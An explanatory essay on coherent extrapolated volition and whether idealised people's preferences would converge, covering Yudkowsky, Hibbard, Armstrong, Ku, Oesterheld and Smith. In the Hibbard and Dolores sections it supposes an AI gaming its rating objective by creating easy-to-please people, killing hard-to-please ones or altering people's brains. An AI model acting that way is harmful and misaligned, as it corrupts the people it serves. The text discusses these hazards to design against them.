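# Preference Convergence under Extrapolation: Would Idealised Versions of People Agree About the Future?

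## What it means to extrapolate a preference

Extrapolating a preference means working out what a person would want after specified improvements, such as more knowledge or more time to think. Under some proposals for the goal of a very capable AI, the AI would model an improved version of each person, present these versions with a set of possible futures, and act on what they agree about. The best known is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. Nobody has built such a system, and it is not known how much the improved versions of different people would agree about.

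The simplest case in Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) concerns a man called Fred and two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A only because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. A helper who gives him box A respects his decision but leaves him without the diamond. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B even while he is asking for box A.

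Only Fred's belief about the boxes has to change here. Yudkowsky described the operation in a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong. The operation takes a model of how the person decides, separates what he ultimately wants from what he believes, replaces his false beliefs with true ones, and runs the decision again. For someone who reaches for a glass of bleach by mistake, the same operation selects water. The result is easy to check in Fred's case because he would accept it as soon as he looked into the boxes.

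### Harder cases

A person can also lack a desire because a thought has never occurred to him. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* gives the example of Dave, a lonely man who would be much happier with a cat but has never considered getting one. Extrapolating his preferences requires predicting a new desire rather than redirecting an existing one with better information, though Dave would recognise the new desire as his own within a week of owning a cat.

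Yudkowsky next asks Fred what the code of a safe AI should look like, a question much further from what Fred knows. Fred is now a hunter-gatherer from islands where nobody has heard of AI. To answer, he would need to learn whole sciences and new skills, settle moral questions that he does not yet know how to ask, and perhaps become more intelligent. Yudkowsky thinks this education would take years, and he doubts that today's Fred would recognise the man he became. He also concedes that chance events could change the course of Fred's education, and that the different Freds who resulted would probably write different AIs. Some of Fred's present wishes would still apply. He does not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he would not want anyone to build a machine that turned the solar system into paperclips.

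Other hard cases depend on moral argument or on character. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an online reference article on Arbital, describes a man who wants revenge on a rival family until someone talks with him at length about what revenge does to a civilisation over time. In Yudkowsky's example about character, Fred decides to kill Steve and explains that Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred and he has made up the justification. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his own. Yudkowsky supposes that this hope would deepen over the years, and that a Fred with less hatred would be horrified at the plan. He concludes that Fred's volition does not include the killing.

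That conclusion favours one part of Fred over another because Fred himself would favour it, and it uses no new fact about Steve. Arbital acknowledges that this kind of self-control raises the further problem of which parts of a person should control the others. More experience is not a reliable guide either. Yudkowsky remarks that a version of himself addicted to heroin would think heroin an excellent idea, and he does not want that opinion to count as a reason to give him heroin. So somebody must specify which changes are improvements, and Arbital concedes that even a phrase like "know more" seems value-laden.

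Yudkowsky would have people extrapolate each other's preferences only a short way. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter, because people extrapolate each other badly and are too fond of interfering in others' lives in the name of helping them. An AI that extrapolated further would need a strong justification.

### Why anyone would give an AI such a target

One alternative is to have the AI do what people ask. As with Fred, their requests could rest on mistakes, but a powerful and obedient machine would carry them out on a larger scale, and the people who made them would live with the results. People are also bad at identifying their own motives. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) describes an experiment in which researchers showed men pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes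 the researchers secretly swapped the photographs before asking the men to explain their choice. Very few of the men noticed, and the rest explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected. A snap choice between photographs differs greatly from a considered view about the future of humanity, but the result is evidence against accepting people's accounts of their own wishes without question.

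Another alternative is to write down a list of values and have the AI pursue it permanently, but this would preserve any mistakes in the list. Arbital suggests that the ancient Greeks would have included glorious death in battle. Yudkowsky points to racial segregation on American buses, which was within living memory when he wrote, and asks whether people a few years on will see the present as barbaric too.

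It would also preserve their omissions. Yudkowsky treats human motivation, for the sake of argument, as a sum of several hundred components, each a function of the outcome. Ten commandments would capture at most ten of these, and only roughly. An AI that maximised those ten would sacrifice the others whenever doing so increased the total for the ten, for instance by keeping people safe at the expense of their liberty.

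Letting the AI's values drift is also not enough, because not every change is an improvement. Arbital notes that a civilisation left alone for a thousand years might have damaged its members' brains so that they felt permanent bliss, in which case its opinions would be worth little. The designers need to describe good directions of change without specifying the final values. Arbital suggests learning facts, considering more arguments and understanding oneself better.

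People who disagree about values might still accept a procedure of this kind. Arbital compares them to two physicists who believe in different masses for the electron. Each would object if the other programmed his own figure into an AI, and neither would want to use a figure in between, but both could accept an AI that worked out the mass from the evidence. The comparison is limited because the electron has one mass, whereas two people's extrapolated wishes may differ. Arbital grants this, and bases its case on the claim that nobody has a good argument for extrapolating only their own wishes that would persuade everyone else.

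The designers are still responsible because they choose the extrapolation procedure, and Yudkowsky accepts that their choice may have a huge effect on the outcome.

Yudkowsky's 2004 formula defines humankind's coherent extrapolated volition as what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. The AI follows these wishes only where the extrapolation "converges rather than diverges" and where the wishes "cohere rather than interfere". People should also endorse how the AI extrapolates and interprets their wishes. Yudkowsky's detailed rules for measuring agreement are separate from this formula. He meant the whole proposal as a first step, a way of asking humanity what to do next.

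He wrote that if a grand unifying moral theory exists and is the same for everyone, extrapolated people would find it, but he thought its existence "quite unlikely". Arbital likewise calls it unlikely that all human beings have the same implicit moral questions. CEV therefore relies on agreement about some things, such as not letting a machine turn everyone into paperclips, and leaves others, such as pizza toppings, alone.

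### Agents, paths and utility functions

Defining agreement more exactly requires three terms. An *idealised agent* is the model of a person that extrapolation produces. A *candidate future* is a possible future that the idealised agents judge. A *path* is the sequence of facts, arguments and experiences that extrapolation takes a person through. Fred's years of schooling are one path, and the same lessons in a different order are another.

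Many versions of the idea also give each idealised agent a *utility function*. This is an assignment of numbers to outcomes such that the agent prefers the outcome, or gamble, with the higher expected number. If u(x) is the number for outcome x, a gamble that yields x with probability p and y otherwise has the expected number

p · u(x) + (1 − p) · u(y).

Suppose an agent gives 10 to a future in which people live happily for centuries, 6 to a future like the present but without poverty, and 0 to human extinction. A gamble with a 50 per cent chance of the long, happy lives and a 50 per cent chance of extinction is worth 5, so the agent prefers a guaranteed future without poverty. If the chance of the long, happy lives rises to 70 per cent, the gamble is worth 7, and the agent takes it. The numbers represent both how the agent ranks the futures and how much risk it would accept for one over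 another.

Real people do not have such numbers. As Yudkowsky puts it, "Human psychology doesn't run on utility functions". Arbital's example is someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No assignment of numbers fits these preferences, because it would have to satisfy u(onions) > u(pineapple) > u(mushrooms) > u(onions). Muehlhauser and Helm add that people choose differently when the same options are worded differently.

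There are two ways to respond to circular preferences. Muehlhauser and Helm conjecture that the part of the brain that plans ahead may contain a hidden, consistent utility function, while cruder habit-based systems distort people's actual choices. Arbital takes the more practical approach of telling the pizza eater that his preferences are circular and finding out what he wants then. His answer might depend on how someone explains this to him, and Arbital allows for that by falling back on simpler kinds of help, such as letting him choose his own toppings. Either way, the modeller has to find or supply a consistent ranking, because behaviour alone doesn't reveal one.

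### Convergence within a person and between people

Ann is choosing between a flat by the river and one by the station, and she can visit either first. If she ends up wanting the river flat whichever she visits first, her preferences show *convergence within a person*, meaning that different paths from the same starting point lead to the same settled preferences. If instead she prefers whichever flat she sees first and measures the other against it, her preferences are *path dependent*.

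*Convergence between people* means that the idealised agents of different people have the same preferences, either on everything or on some question. Suppose Ann wants to drive to the coast and her friend Ben wants to take the train. Both then learn that floods have closed the road, and now they both want to take the train.

Let R(Ann, p) be Ann's ranking of the options at the end of path p. Ann's preferences converge if R(Ann, p) = R(Ann, q) for any two paths p and q. Ann and Ben agree along a shared path p if R(Ann, p) = R(Ben, p), even if their rankings differ on other paths.

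One person's extrapolated preferences can be stable, meaning that they don't depend on the order in which the person learns things, without matching another person's. Ann may hate olives and Ben love them, whatever each of them learns and in whatever order. Two people can also agree without having stable preferences. Suppose Ann and Ben are looking for a flat together, and both prefer whichever one they see first. They will agree on the river flat if they start at the river, and on the station flat if they start at the station. A simulation that tried only one order would show them agreeing on a flat, but not that their choice depended on the order.

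A stronger kind of agreement requires Ann and Ben to end with the same ranking whichever path each of them takes. Then R(Ann, p) = R(Ben, r) = R(Ann, q) for any paths p, q and r, so Ann's own ranking must also be the same on every path. If even one person's final ranking depends on the path, people cannot all agree in this stronger sense. They may still agree on particular questions whichever paths they take. For example, the many possible Freds write different AIs, but presumably none of them writes one that turns the solar system into paperclips.

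### Older accounts of what is good for a person

Philosophers used informed versions of people long before anyone proposed them as a target for AI, mostly to say what is good for a single person. Richard Brandt considered a desire rational if it would survive what he called "cognitive psychotherapy", which Loeb (1995) explains as the fullest criticism and correction by facts and logic. Velleman (1988) describes the procedure as one in which the person vividly and repeatedly pictures every piece of available information that could affect his desires. For Brandt, "good" means whatever it is rational to desire after this procedure.

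In the LessWrong essay, crazy88 and a co-author illustrate a problem with a simple version of this idea. Someone who wants to see a film has good reason to look up the times, but a fully informed version of her already knows them, so that version has no wish to look. Peter Railton's solution, quoted in *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), is to ask the informed person what he would want his ordinary self to want if he were in that self's position. Rosati (1995) calls such theories "Ideal Advisor" accounts. Judging candidate futures requires the same care, because ordinary people with ordinary needs would have to live in them.

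The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes John Rawls's method of the same name, in which a person adjusts general principles and considered moral judgements to each other until the two agree. In the wide version, which Rawls endorsed, the person also weighs rival principles and the arguments for them, and may give up any initial judgement.

As crazy88 and the co-author point out, an Ideal Advisor theory defines what it is for something to be good for a person, so a single clear counterexample can refute it. CEV, by contrast, is a method for finding out roughly what people value, and it can still work with some error.

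The older accounts also leave open how far idealised people would agree. In *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), David Lewis counted a thing as a value exactly when we would be inclined to value it under ideal conditions, and he listed who "we" are among the questions his definition raises. *On the limits of idealized values* discusses a view on which a person's idealised attitudes make a thing valuable relative to that person. All idealised people may turn out to have the same attitudes, but the view does not require it.

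## How a simulation of idealised agents would be built and compared

Most proposals for using simulation to test whether idealised people would agree share five steps. The designers choose whose preferences count, model each person, and idealise each model, expressing the result as a utility function. Each idealised agent then rates the candidate futures, and the system compares the ratings and keeps what the agents agree about.

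Dolores's short LessWrong post, *Brief Question about FAI approaches*, comes close to this form. It suggested that an AI could model every person, run the models through each future that its choices might produce, ask them how satisfied they are, and average the answers. A commenter restated the idea with sets of futures F, agents A and tests T. The AI applies every test to every agent in every future, converts the results to a shared numerical scale, and picks the future with the highest average. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) sets out a similar procedure in equations. Neither Dolores nor Hibbard idealises the people. Yudkowsky does, but he gives no equations for it.

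### Choosing and modelling the people

The designers need a list of people and enough information to predict how each would judge things they have never seen. Yudkowsky allowed for either a complete readout of a person's brain or an approximate model of the mind. Hibbard would have an AI learn models of people by watching them talk to personal assistants, deal with one another and move about the world. He sees a circular problem, because learning human values accurately takes a powerful AI, and a powerful AI is dangerous unless it already has good values. He therefore proposes two systems, one that only learns the models and another that acts on them once they are finished.

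The choice of people also affects the AI's incentives. Hibbard counts everyone alive when the acting system starts, and parents or guardians answer for young children. If the system also counted people it had yet to create, it could raise the average rating by creating people who are easy to please. It could also raise the average by killing people who are hard to please if the dead were left out, so he scores a dead person's rating as zero. He would still update the list over time, and its current members would decide by consensus who joins.

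He concedes that this universe has too few resources to compute his equations exactly, and he calls the watching "very intrusive". A commenter on Dolores's post also raised the moral objection that sufficiently detailed models of people might themselves be people, and that the simulation would not be giving them the best possible lives.

### Idealising the models

Arbital's standard is a person who knows all the facts, has considered all the arguments, and has perfect self-knowledge and self-control. The system would need those facts and arguments, and a rule for how each one changes the model. Nobody has such a rule except for simple corrections, such as telling Fred which box holds the diamond. *Position* (2026), which argues for building AI on fixed requirements such as accuracy and honesty, objects that CEV "requires solving the whole extrapolation problem". It adds that people can already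 check an AI's accuracy against the world, but have no such check on CEV's output. Fred can open the box to see whether the diamond is there, but if a simulated Fred gives up his religion after ten years of study, nobody can check whether the real Fred would have done the same.

The designers also have to choose the order in which an idealised agent meets the arguments. Ten arguments can come in 3,628,800 orders, so a system could try only a sample of the orders for any serious course of study. If the order changes the result, the designers must pick one order, combine the results somehow, or accept that the person has no settled preference on the matter.

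The simulation's designers must also decide whether to idealise people separately or together. Yudkowsky did not want to extrapolate the person someone would become "alone in a padded cell", because real people change through contact with others. He thought this contact was probably too complex to predict, though no more so than an individual. Simulating people together is closer to how they would really develop, but it makes agreement harder to interpret, since the agents may agree only because they influenced each other.

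Hibbard avoids most of this by using people's present values and relearning them as humanity changes, so that the AI does not keep serving old prejudices. His method still removes some factual mistakes, because the AI predicts the consequences of its actions and the simulated people only judge them. But the simulated people keep their moral mistakes until the real people outgrow them.

### Expressing preferences as a utility function

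An agent with a utility function can rank any two candidate futures and any two gambles over such futures. Hibbard points out that incomplete or circular preferences do not determine a most preferred outcome, so an AI given them has no definite goal.

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that a utility function fits an agent's preferences if those preferences meet four conditions:

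- They are complete. Given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- They are transitive. An agent who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z.
- They are continuous. If the agent prefers x to y and y to z, then some gamble between x and z is exactly as good as y. Someone who would refuse even a one-in-a-trillion risk of extinction, whatever the reward, breaks this condition.
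- They are independent of what else is in a gamble. An agent who prefers the train to the car also prefers "train if the coin lands heads, stay at home if tails" to "car if heads, stay at home if tails".

These conditions concern consistency only, and an agent who wants nothing but paperclips can meet all four. They also leave the scale open. If u fits an agent's preferences, then so does

v(x) = a · u(x) + b

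for any positive a and any b, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit both fit the same temperatures. A modeller can therefore set the best future at 100 and the worst at 0, and find the numbers in between by asking about gambles. If an agent is indifferent between some future and a 70 per cent chance of the best with a 30 per cent chance of the worst, that future scores 70.

Real people do not meet the conditions. The pizza eater with circular tastes breaks transitivity, and Yudkowsky accepted that any use of utility functions implies some mismatch with people's actual decisions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and disputes that such functions can represent human preferences. It points to people's limited ability to reason, to values that cannot be measured on a common scale, and to preferences that people construct rather than already have.

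Values without a common measure violate completeness. Someone may be unable to rank a life as a musician against a life as a doctor, and still be unable to if the doctor's salary rises slightly. Assigning each life a number can't represent this, because if the two numbers were equal, the pay rise would settle the choice.

A modeller who fills such gaps can create agreement that was not there. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that leading language models systematically fail to tell when someone's stated preferences determine an action and when they leave it open. It warns that a system that aggregates preferences in this way produces an "artificial consensus". The same could happen in a simulation of idealised agents, though the experiments did not involve any. If Ann and Ben have no view on a question and the modeller completes both rankings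 by the same rule, they will seem to agree.

Hibbard responds to this kind of worry by saying that any proposal must turn human values into numbers or symbols if a computer is to use them. He also expects averaging over many people to filter out the inconsistencies in each person's ratings. That works for random errors, but an error that most people share would remain in the average.

### Rating the candidate futures

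Each agent now needs a list of futures and some way to inspect them. Hibbard has the AI connect two copies of its model of the world, one set in the present and one in the future under review. The simulated person in the present explores a short stretch of that future and gives it a number between 0 and 1. Because the model is probabilistic, the person may respond in different ways on different runs, so Hibbard takes the average of the responses, weighted by their probability:

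u = Σ P(z) · w(z) / Σ P(z)

Here z is one way the interview might go, P(z) is its probability and w(z) is the number the person gives. If a simulated woman gives 0.8 with probability three quarters and 0.4 with probability one quarter, her rating is 0.7.

Hibbard asks the present person to rate the future because an AI could corrupt her future self. If her future self gave the rating, the AI could raise it by operating on her brain. But the present person has only looked at the life she is judging. Hibbard admits that this makes her rating less accurate than if she had lived it, but thinks it reasonable to expect that people on the whole would give low ratings to catastrophes.

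Dolores's proposal takes ratings from people living in the future and guards against brain surgery with a veto. The AI shows each person the future self she would become, and if she does not accept that self as a continuation of herself, the rating counts as zero. A commenter objected that a racist could then veto a future self who was no longer racist. Dolores accepted this and asked whether the critic would rather have the designers build their own morality into the machine. The commenter also doubted that the question of what counts as a "valid continuation" is meaningful enough to answer. Another commenter thought the proposal hid the hard part inside the tests, because asking people how satisfied they are gives a useful number only if satisfaction is what matters.

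Idealised agents fall between these two designs. They know more than present people, so they can judge a strange future better, but the process that gave them this knowledge could also have corrupted them.

### Comparing the ratings

Suppose three idealised agents rate four futures from 0 to 100. In P, Earth stays much as it is and changes slowly. In Q, people live in many self-governing communities. In R, technology has remade humanity into a single civilisation. In S, humanity goes extinct.

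| | P: Earth preserved | Q: many communities | R: one remade civilisation | S: extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 100 | 70 | 20 | 0 |
| Ben | 10 | 65 | 100 | 0 |
| Chen | 100 | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| Total | 210 | 195 | 150 | 0 |

If the system adds the ratings, P wins with 210. But Ben rates P at 10, which means he is indifferent between P and a 10 per cent chance of R with a 90 per cent chance of extinction. Adding always produces a winner or a tie, however much the agents disagree. A different rule for combining the ratings, or a longer list of futures, could select a different future.

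The totals also depend on the scale. Suppose Ben's numbers ran from 0 to 1,000 instead, so that he gave P 100, Q 650 and R 1,000. His preferences would be exactly the same, but the totals would become 300 for P, 780 for Q and 1,050 for R, and R would win. *Normalisation* prevents this by rescaling everyone's numbers in the same way before adding them. The simplest method sets each person's worst future at 0 and best at 100:

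v(x) = 100 · (u(x) − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

This returns Ben's numbers to 10, 65 and 100. It also assumes that the gap between best and worst matters equally to everyone, and nothing in their preferences shows that it does. Chen may care less than Ben about how things turn out.

Hibbard has everyone answer on a scale from 0 to 1, which he compares to "one person, one vote". He grants that there is no rigorous basis for adding the numbers, but argues that a system unable to combine people's values would have to serve one person, who would become a dictator. He prefers a modified average in which raising a low rating counts for more than raising a high one, much as progressive taxes favour the poor.

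People might also settle on a scale among themselves. In *Accommodation dynamics for comparing utilities with others*, Narens and Skyrms (2017) model agents who interact and adjust how they compare their utilities until they reach a shared convention, which they may come to regard as an objective truth. Idealised agents could do the same, but their agreement about the scale would result from their interactions rather than from discovering a correct one.

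### Armstrong's model

Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote *CEV-inspired models* because he thought that arguments about CEV were making no progress without explicit models. He could imagine steps that led his own extrapolated volition to want the death of the universe, and he found this no more credible than the claim that CEV would solve every problem. He argued that people could improve even a bad model.

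In his model, the AI first works out what a person would choose in many situations, including ones that will never arise. Where these choices violate transitivity or independence, it uses the person's *meta-preferences* (preferences about their own preferences) to calculate how they would remove the inconsistency if asked. If the person doesn't know why consistency matters, the AI derives several consistent sets of preferences from their choices and works out which set they would pick.

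For example, the AI could offer the pizza eater three consistent rankings of his toppings, each of which keeps two of his circular choices and reverses the third. He would pick one. Everyone then has a utility function, which the AI scales so that 1 is the result the person would expect if it did exactly what they wanted, and 0 is the result they would expect if it worked completely against them. The AI then adds the functions and maximises the total.

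This idealisation is modest because it makes people consistent without educating them. Armstrong called the model simplistic and listed several problems he was ignoring. Some people refuse to choose, which breaks completeness. Others put one value absolutely ahead of another, which breaks continuity. For them, no amount of comfort might make up for any loss of liberty.

Commenters objected to the normalisation. Alice and Bob both like cookies, and Bob also hates whippings. To use invented numbers, suppose a cookie is worth 1 to each of them, and a whipping is worth −9 to Bob and nothing to Alice. Bob's scale then runs from −9 to 1, so after normalisation a cookie adds only 0.1 to his total, while it adds 1 to Alice's. The AI therefore gives the cookie to Alice because of whippings that would never happen. Armstrong proposed discarding, before normalising, every future that the AI could improve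 for someone without making it worse for anyone else, which removes the whippings. The same problem came up in the discussion of Dolores's post, where a commenter suggested setting everyone's scale by a basket of familiar outcomes instead of by extremes.

Another objection was that people could game the system. Lying would not help, because the AI calculates preferences instead of accepting reports, but someone who knew the method could try to change his own preferences in advance. If Ben came to rate P at 0 and Q at 100, the totals in the table would be 200 for P and 230 for Q. Q would then replace P, and Ben originally preferred Q to P. Armstrong replied that no method can both remove this temptation and always avoid outcomes that everyone would trade for something else. Letting a coin decide whose favourite future comes about gives nobody a reason to pretend. But if Ana and Ben were the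 only people involved, a coin toss between P and R would be worth 60 to her and 55 to him, and both would do better with Q. One suggestion was to use the preferences people would have had if they had expected a method like the coin toss.

A commenter asked about someone who wants as many paperclips as possible. On Armstrong's scale, turning everything into paperclips scores 1 for this person, and a single paperclip scores close to 0. Armstrong agreed, and concluded that part of the universe would probably become paperclips. Adding people's utilities does not filter out a strange wish, even when nobody else shares it.

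He said that comparing utilities between people was hard but possible, in reply to the complaint that economists consider it impossible. Many methods exist, but none has every desirable property. He thought scaling by best and worst had more of these properties than the other methods.

The most ambitious suggestion was to use the first version of the model to design the next. Its answers to questions about how to combine preferences, repair inconsistencies, and treat animals or people in comas would define a second version, which would then be asked the same questions. The commenter who proposed this recognised that the series might converge, oscillate, diverge to something unreasonable, or end in different places depending on where it started. One reply was that the series would usually stop changing permanently once a version became a utility function.

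### Ku's MetaEthical.AI

June Ku's MetaEthical.AI is much more detailed, and she published it as computer code. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world, including every adult human brain. Ku aims to turn a philosophical problem into an engineering one.

The system first looks for the decision algorithm that each brain carries out, which describes the brain in terms of beliefs and preferences instead of cells. This description must match the brain's causal structure, be short but still predict behaviour, and be charitable, treating the person as coherent and good at pursuing their own goals. For example, a man who reaches for a glass of bleach might want bleach, or he might want water and have mistaken the glass. Both descriptions predict the reach, but the second also predicts that he will stop when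 he reads the label, and it makes more sense of the rest of his life.

The next stage derives the person's rational utility function. Besides ordinary wants, people have standards for what to value and how to decide, which Ku calls higher-order criteria. The system simulates many ways the person might develop and combines the resulting values. It gives more weight to versions who better satisfied the original person's criteria without unrelated changes to their values. Fred hopes to outgrow his hatred, so a version of him who did so through reflection would get far more weight than one who became gentle after a head injury.

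The system then restates these values in terms of facts about the world. This is needed because each person's concepts are in their own head, and two people's utility functions can be compared only if both are about the same events. Ku starts from sensations, which refer to themselves, and builds other meanings from them through logical and causal combinations such as "the cause of this sensation". Finally, a social welfare function, a rule for combining many people's preferences into one group ranking, produces the AI's goal.

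A commenter doubted that anyone knew how to compute some of the functions in the code, such as the one that maps each brain to its rational self's values. Ku replied that she knew of only one uncomputable part, the length of the shortest program that would produce some data, and that an approximation could replace it. She said the rest was computable in principle but might take an absurdly long time. About 42 per cent of the procedures had automated tests, mostly the easier ones, since code for an infinitely powerful computer is hard to test on a real one. Her reply supports the claim that the definition is precise, but gives no reason to think anyone could run the code. Another commenter thought the definition might still serve as a model of the ideal.

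Critics also asked how the system would tell an improvement from a distortion, since what one person considers a bias may be a matter of taste to another. Ku answered that a distortion is any change in values that the person's own higher-order criteria do not govern. This answer relies heavily on those criteria, which real people may hold only vaguely. Another critic suggested that people competing for status might want to prevent further reflection from changing their views. Ku replied that the system would follow only correct reasoning from their underlying norms. She does not believe that all possible agents share the same norms, but she expects a large overlap among humans, with some differences due to upbringing and surroundings.

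The social welfare function originally worked from the order in which people ranked outcomes. A commenter asked how it would choose between a middling outcome and an even chance of the best or the worst, and Ku agreed that the rankings would have to cover gambles too. In the table, Ben's order is R, Q, P, S, which doesn't show that he thinks P is barely better than extinction. The same commenter noticed that the group's compromise could change if the system treated two outcomes as one. For now, Ku takes the division of the world into outcomes as given.

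### Starting from physics, or asking the person

Ku's system at least knows which objects are brains. Oesterheld (2018), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, assumes less, and tries to find preferences in a world described only by its physics. His worlds are cellular automata, which are sets of cells that change state according to fixed rules. Nothing in them carries the label "agent". For any structure s in such a world, he asks how probable it is that someone who wanted to maximise a utility function u would have chosen that structure, and applies Bayes' theorem:

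P(u | s) = P(s | u) · P(u) / P(s)

The term P(s | u) is high when the structure is unusually good at bringing about what u values. P(u) is higher for simpler goals, so a contrived goal that happens to fit the structure gets little weight. Goals that would be achieved anyway also get little weight. For example, disorder increases almost everywhere, so its increase around an object is no evidence that the object has that goal. Oesterheld then takes the average of the utility functions, weighted by these probabilities, and adds the results for every structure that ever exists.

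He says that nobody can compute this, even for a simple automaton, and that in the real world it would require information about every particle. Trivial objects with trivial preferences might also dominate the sum. He notes that u and 2u describe the same preferences although 2u counts double in the total, but he sets this problem of scale aside. His method ascribes preferences to things as they are, not to idealised versions of them.

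Paul Christiano's indirect normativity, which he formalised in 2012, defines an AI's goal as whatever a simulated person would finally write down, given a very long time to think and enormous computing power. It needs no theory of how to read preferences from a brain or any other object. A commenter on Armstrong's model similarly asked why the AI should not simulate each person reaching reflective equilibrium and then ask them what preferences they endorse. Armstrong thought this was possible but harder to define, since somebody would have to say what counts as reflective equilibrium.

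One of Ku's critics preferred Christiano's approach because it assumes less about the nature of morality. Ku objected that it simulates the whole person, biases included. The simulated people might stagnate, go subtly insane in their strange surroundings, or gradually turn into different people whose values no longer reflected the originals'. She would rather identify the part of a person that reasons about values and extrapolate only that. But if her theory of that reasoning is wrong, everything derived from it will be wrong too. She acknowledges this risk and suggests having the system check whether the theory matches what people mean by "ought".

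## The view that informed and rational people would come to agree

Yudkowsky designed CEV to work with partial agreement because he doubted that idealised people would all arrive at one moral theory. The philosopher Michael Smith was more hopeful, arguing in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that fully rational agents would all want the same things, once their different circumstances are taken into account. His fully rational agent closely resembles an idealised agent, though he was not writing about AI. If his argument worked, it would be the strongest reason to expect convergence between people.

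### Smith's argument

Smith wanted to reconcile three claims that seem to conflict: that moral judgements are beliefs about objective facts, that a rational person who makes one has some motivation to act on it, and that beliefs never motivate anyone without a separate desire. He did this by treating a moral judgement as a belief about one's own idealised desires. Someone who thinks she ought to keep a promise believes that she would want herself to keep it if she were fully rational. If she has no wish to keep it, her desires don't fit her belief, and becoming more rational means coming to want to keep it.

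Smith adapted his account of full rationality from Bernard Williams. On this account, a fully rational agent has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly (Strandberg 2024, *Smith on the Practicality and Objectivity of Moral Judgments*). For Smith, correct deliberation includes trying to fit one's desires into a coherent and unified whole. Hubin (1999), in *Converging on values*, describes a case that illustrates this idea. Two people each want their friends to flourish but have no such wish for strangers. They look for a relevant difference between friends and strangers, find none that they are willing to defend, and end up wanting everyone to flourish.

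The argument has five steps:

1. A person has a *normative reason* to do something, meaning a reason that justifies doing it, if her fully rational self would want her to do it.
2. Normative reasons do not depend on what a person happens to want. If one person has a reason to do something, so does anyone else in the same circumstances.
3. So normative reasons exist only if all fully rational agents would want the same thing done in the same circumstances.
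4. Moral argument tends to bring people into agreement, and the best explanation is that rational deliberation leads them to the same moral truths.
5. So there is some ground for confidence that fully rational agents would converge, and that normative reasons exist.

Steps 1 to 3 only state what would have to be true for anyone to have a normative reason. The evidence that rational agents would converge is all in step 4. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, lists three observations that Smith added in support. People share evaluative words (such as "cruel" or "brave"), which requires them to agree about a good deal already. Argument helped to end past disputes that looked as hard to resolve as today's. Some present disputes clearly persist because people have not thought about them rationally. Smith also agreed with Derek Parfit that religious belief had prevented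 moral reasoning from developing freely, so non-religious ethics was still very young.

Smith meant his claim to cover every possible rational agent, human or not, and *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (Smith, 2024) explains why. Suppose every actual person wanted only for the world to contain as much pleasure as possible. They would all agree, but only by accident, and the inhabitants of another possible world might all agree on something else. CEV needs much less than agreement among all possible rational agents because it extrapolates only human preferences, but a proof that covered them all would apply to humans too.

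### What rational agents would have to agree about

People don't expect reason to settle whether beer is better than wine, so Smith counted preferences as part of a person's circumstances. Smith prefers beer, but he and a wine drinker can agree that anyone who prefers wine has a reason to go to the bar with the good wine.

Sobel considers this a strength of Smith's theory, but points out how much agreement it still requires. He borrows a distinction between tastes and ideals from the philosopher Allan Gibbard. Gibbard dislikes spinach but would be happy to eat it if he came to like it, so his preference is a taste. He wants not to be cruel even if he came to enjoy cruelty, so that preference is an ideal. Fully rational agents would have to agree about which preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and share the same ideals, both personal and moral. But some people want to dress fashionably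 even if they stop caring how they look, while others dress well only because they enjoy it. Sobel sees no sign that more information or better reasoning would remove such differences.

Even people with the same ideals can want different futures, because many desires refer to the person who has them. Two runners who both want to win have the same desire in one sense, but only one of them can get what he wants. Smith's convergence requires only that people's desires be the same in this sense. As Sobel explains, agents who each wanted only their own pleasure would count as having converged.

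Howard (2024), in *Convergence and the Agent's Point of View*, argues that desires such as a parent's desire to save their own child conflict with Smith's claim that what is desirable is the same for everyone. Smith accepts that a father may have a reason to save his own drowning child instead of two strangers. Howard imagines two parents who each have a child in the water, with only one life preserver between them. Each has a reason to bring about the outcome that the other has a reason to prevent. Howard's solution is that "saving my child" is a good aim without qualification, although only that child's parent can adopt it in the first person. This may make Smith's theory consistent, but idealised versions of the two parents could still give opposite answers if an AI asked them which child should live.

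Strandberg raises a related problem about advice. In an example of Smith's, a man has just lost a humiliating game of squash. His fully rational self would calmly shake hands with the winner. The actual man badly wants to hit the winner in the face with his racket, so his rational self would advise him to leave the court. Strandberg concludes that even if all fully rational advisers had the same desires, they might give different advice to two people in the same situation because those people want different things. He considers the reply that a person's desires are part of the situation, as with beer and wine, but finds it strained. The problem is less serious when advisers compare candidate futures, since advisers with the same desires could all choose one future in which different people live differently.

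### Whether reasons depend on agreement

Smith's third step suggests a shorter argument for convergence. Everyone surely has a reason to avoid pain. If reasons can exist only if rational agents converge, then rational agents must converge.

Sobel's first objection, that reasons do not require convergence, removes this shortcut. Smith had argued that without convergence, people discussing reasons would be talking past each other, since each would mean reasons relative to himself. Sobel replies that two people can discuss a third person's reasons. If they disagree about whether Ann has a reason to change jobs, they disagree about what Ann would want after deliberating properly, which is a matter of fact, like the effect of red wine on the body.

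Smith also argues that a desire a person merely happens to have is arbitrary and so can't justify anything. Sobel answers that his liking for chocolate ice cream gives him a reason to choose it over vanilla, even though he could be just as rational without that liking. He sees nothing confused in the idea that all reasons depend on desires in this way. Smith's view implies that if rational agents turned out to disagree, nobody would have a reason to avoid pain or to choose a flavour they like over one that disgusts them, which Sobel finds hard to take seriously.

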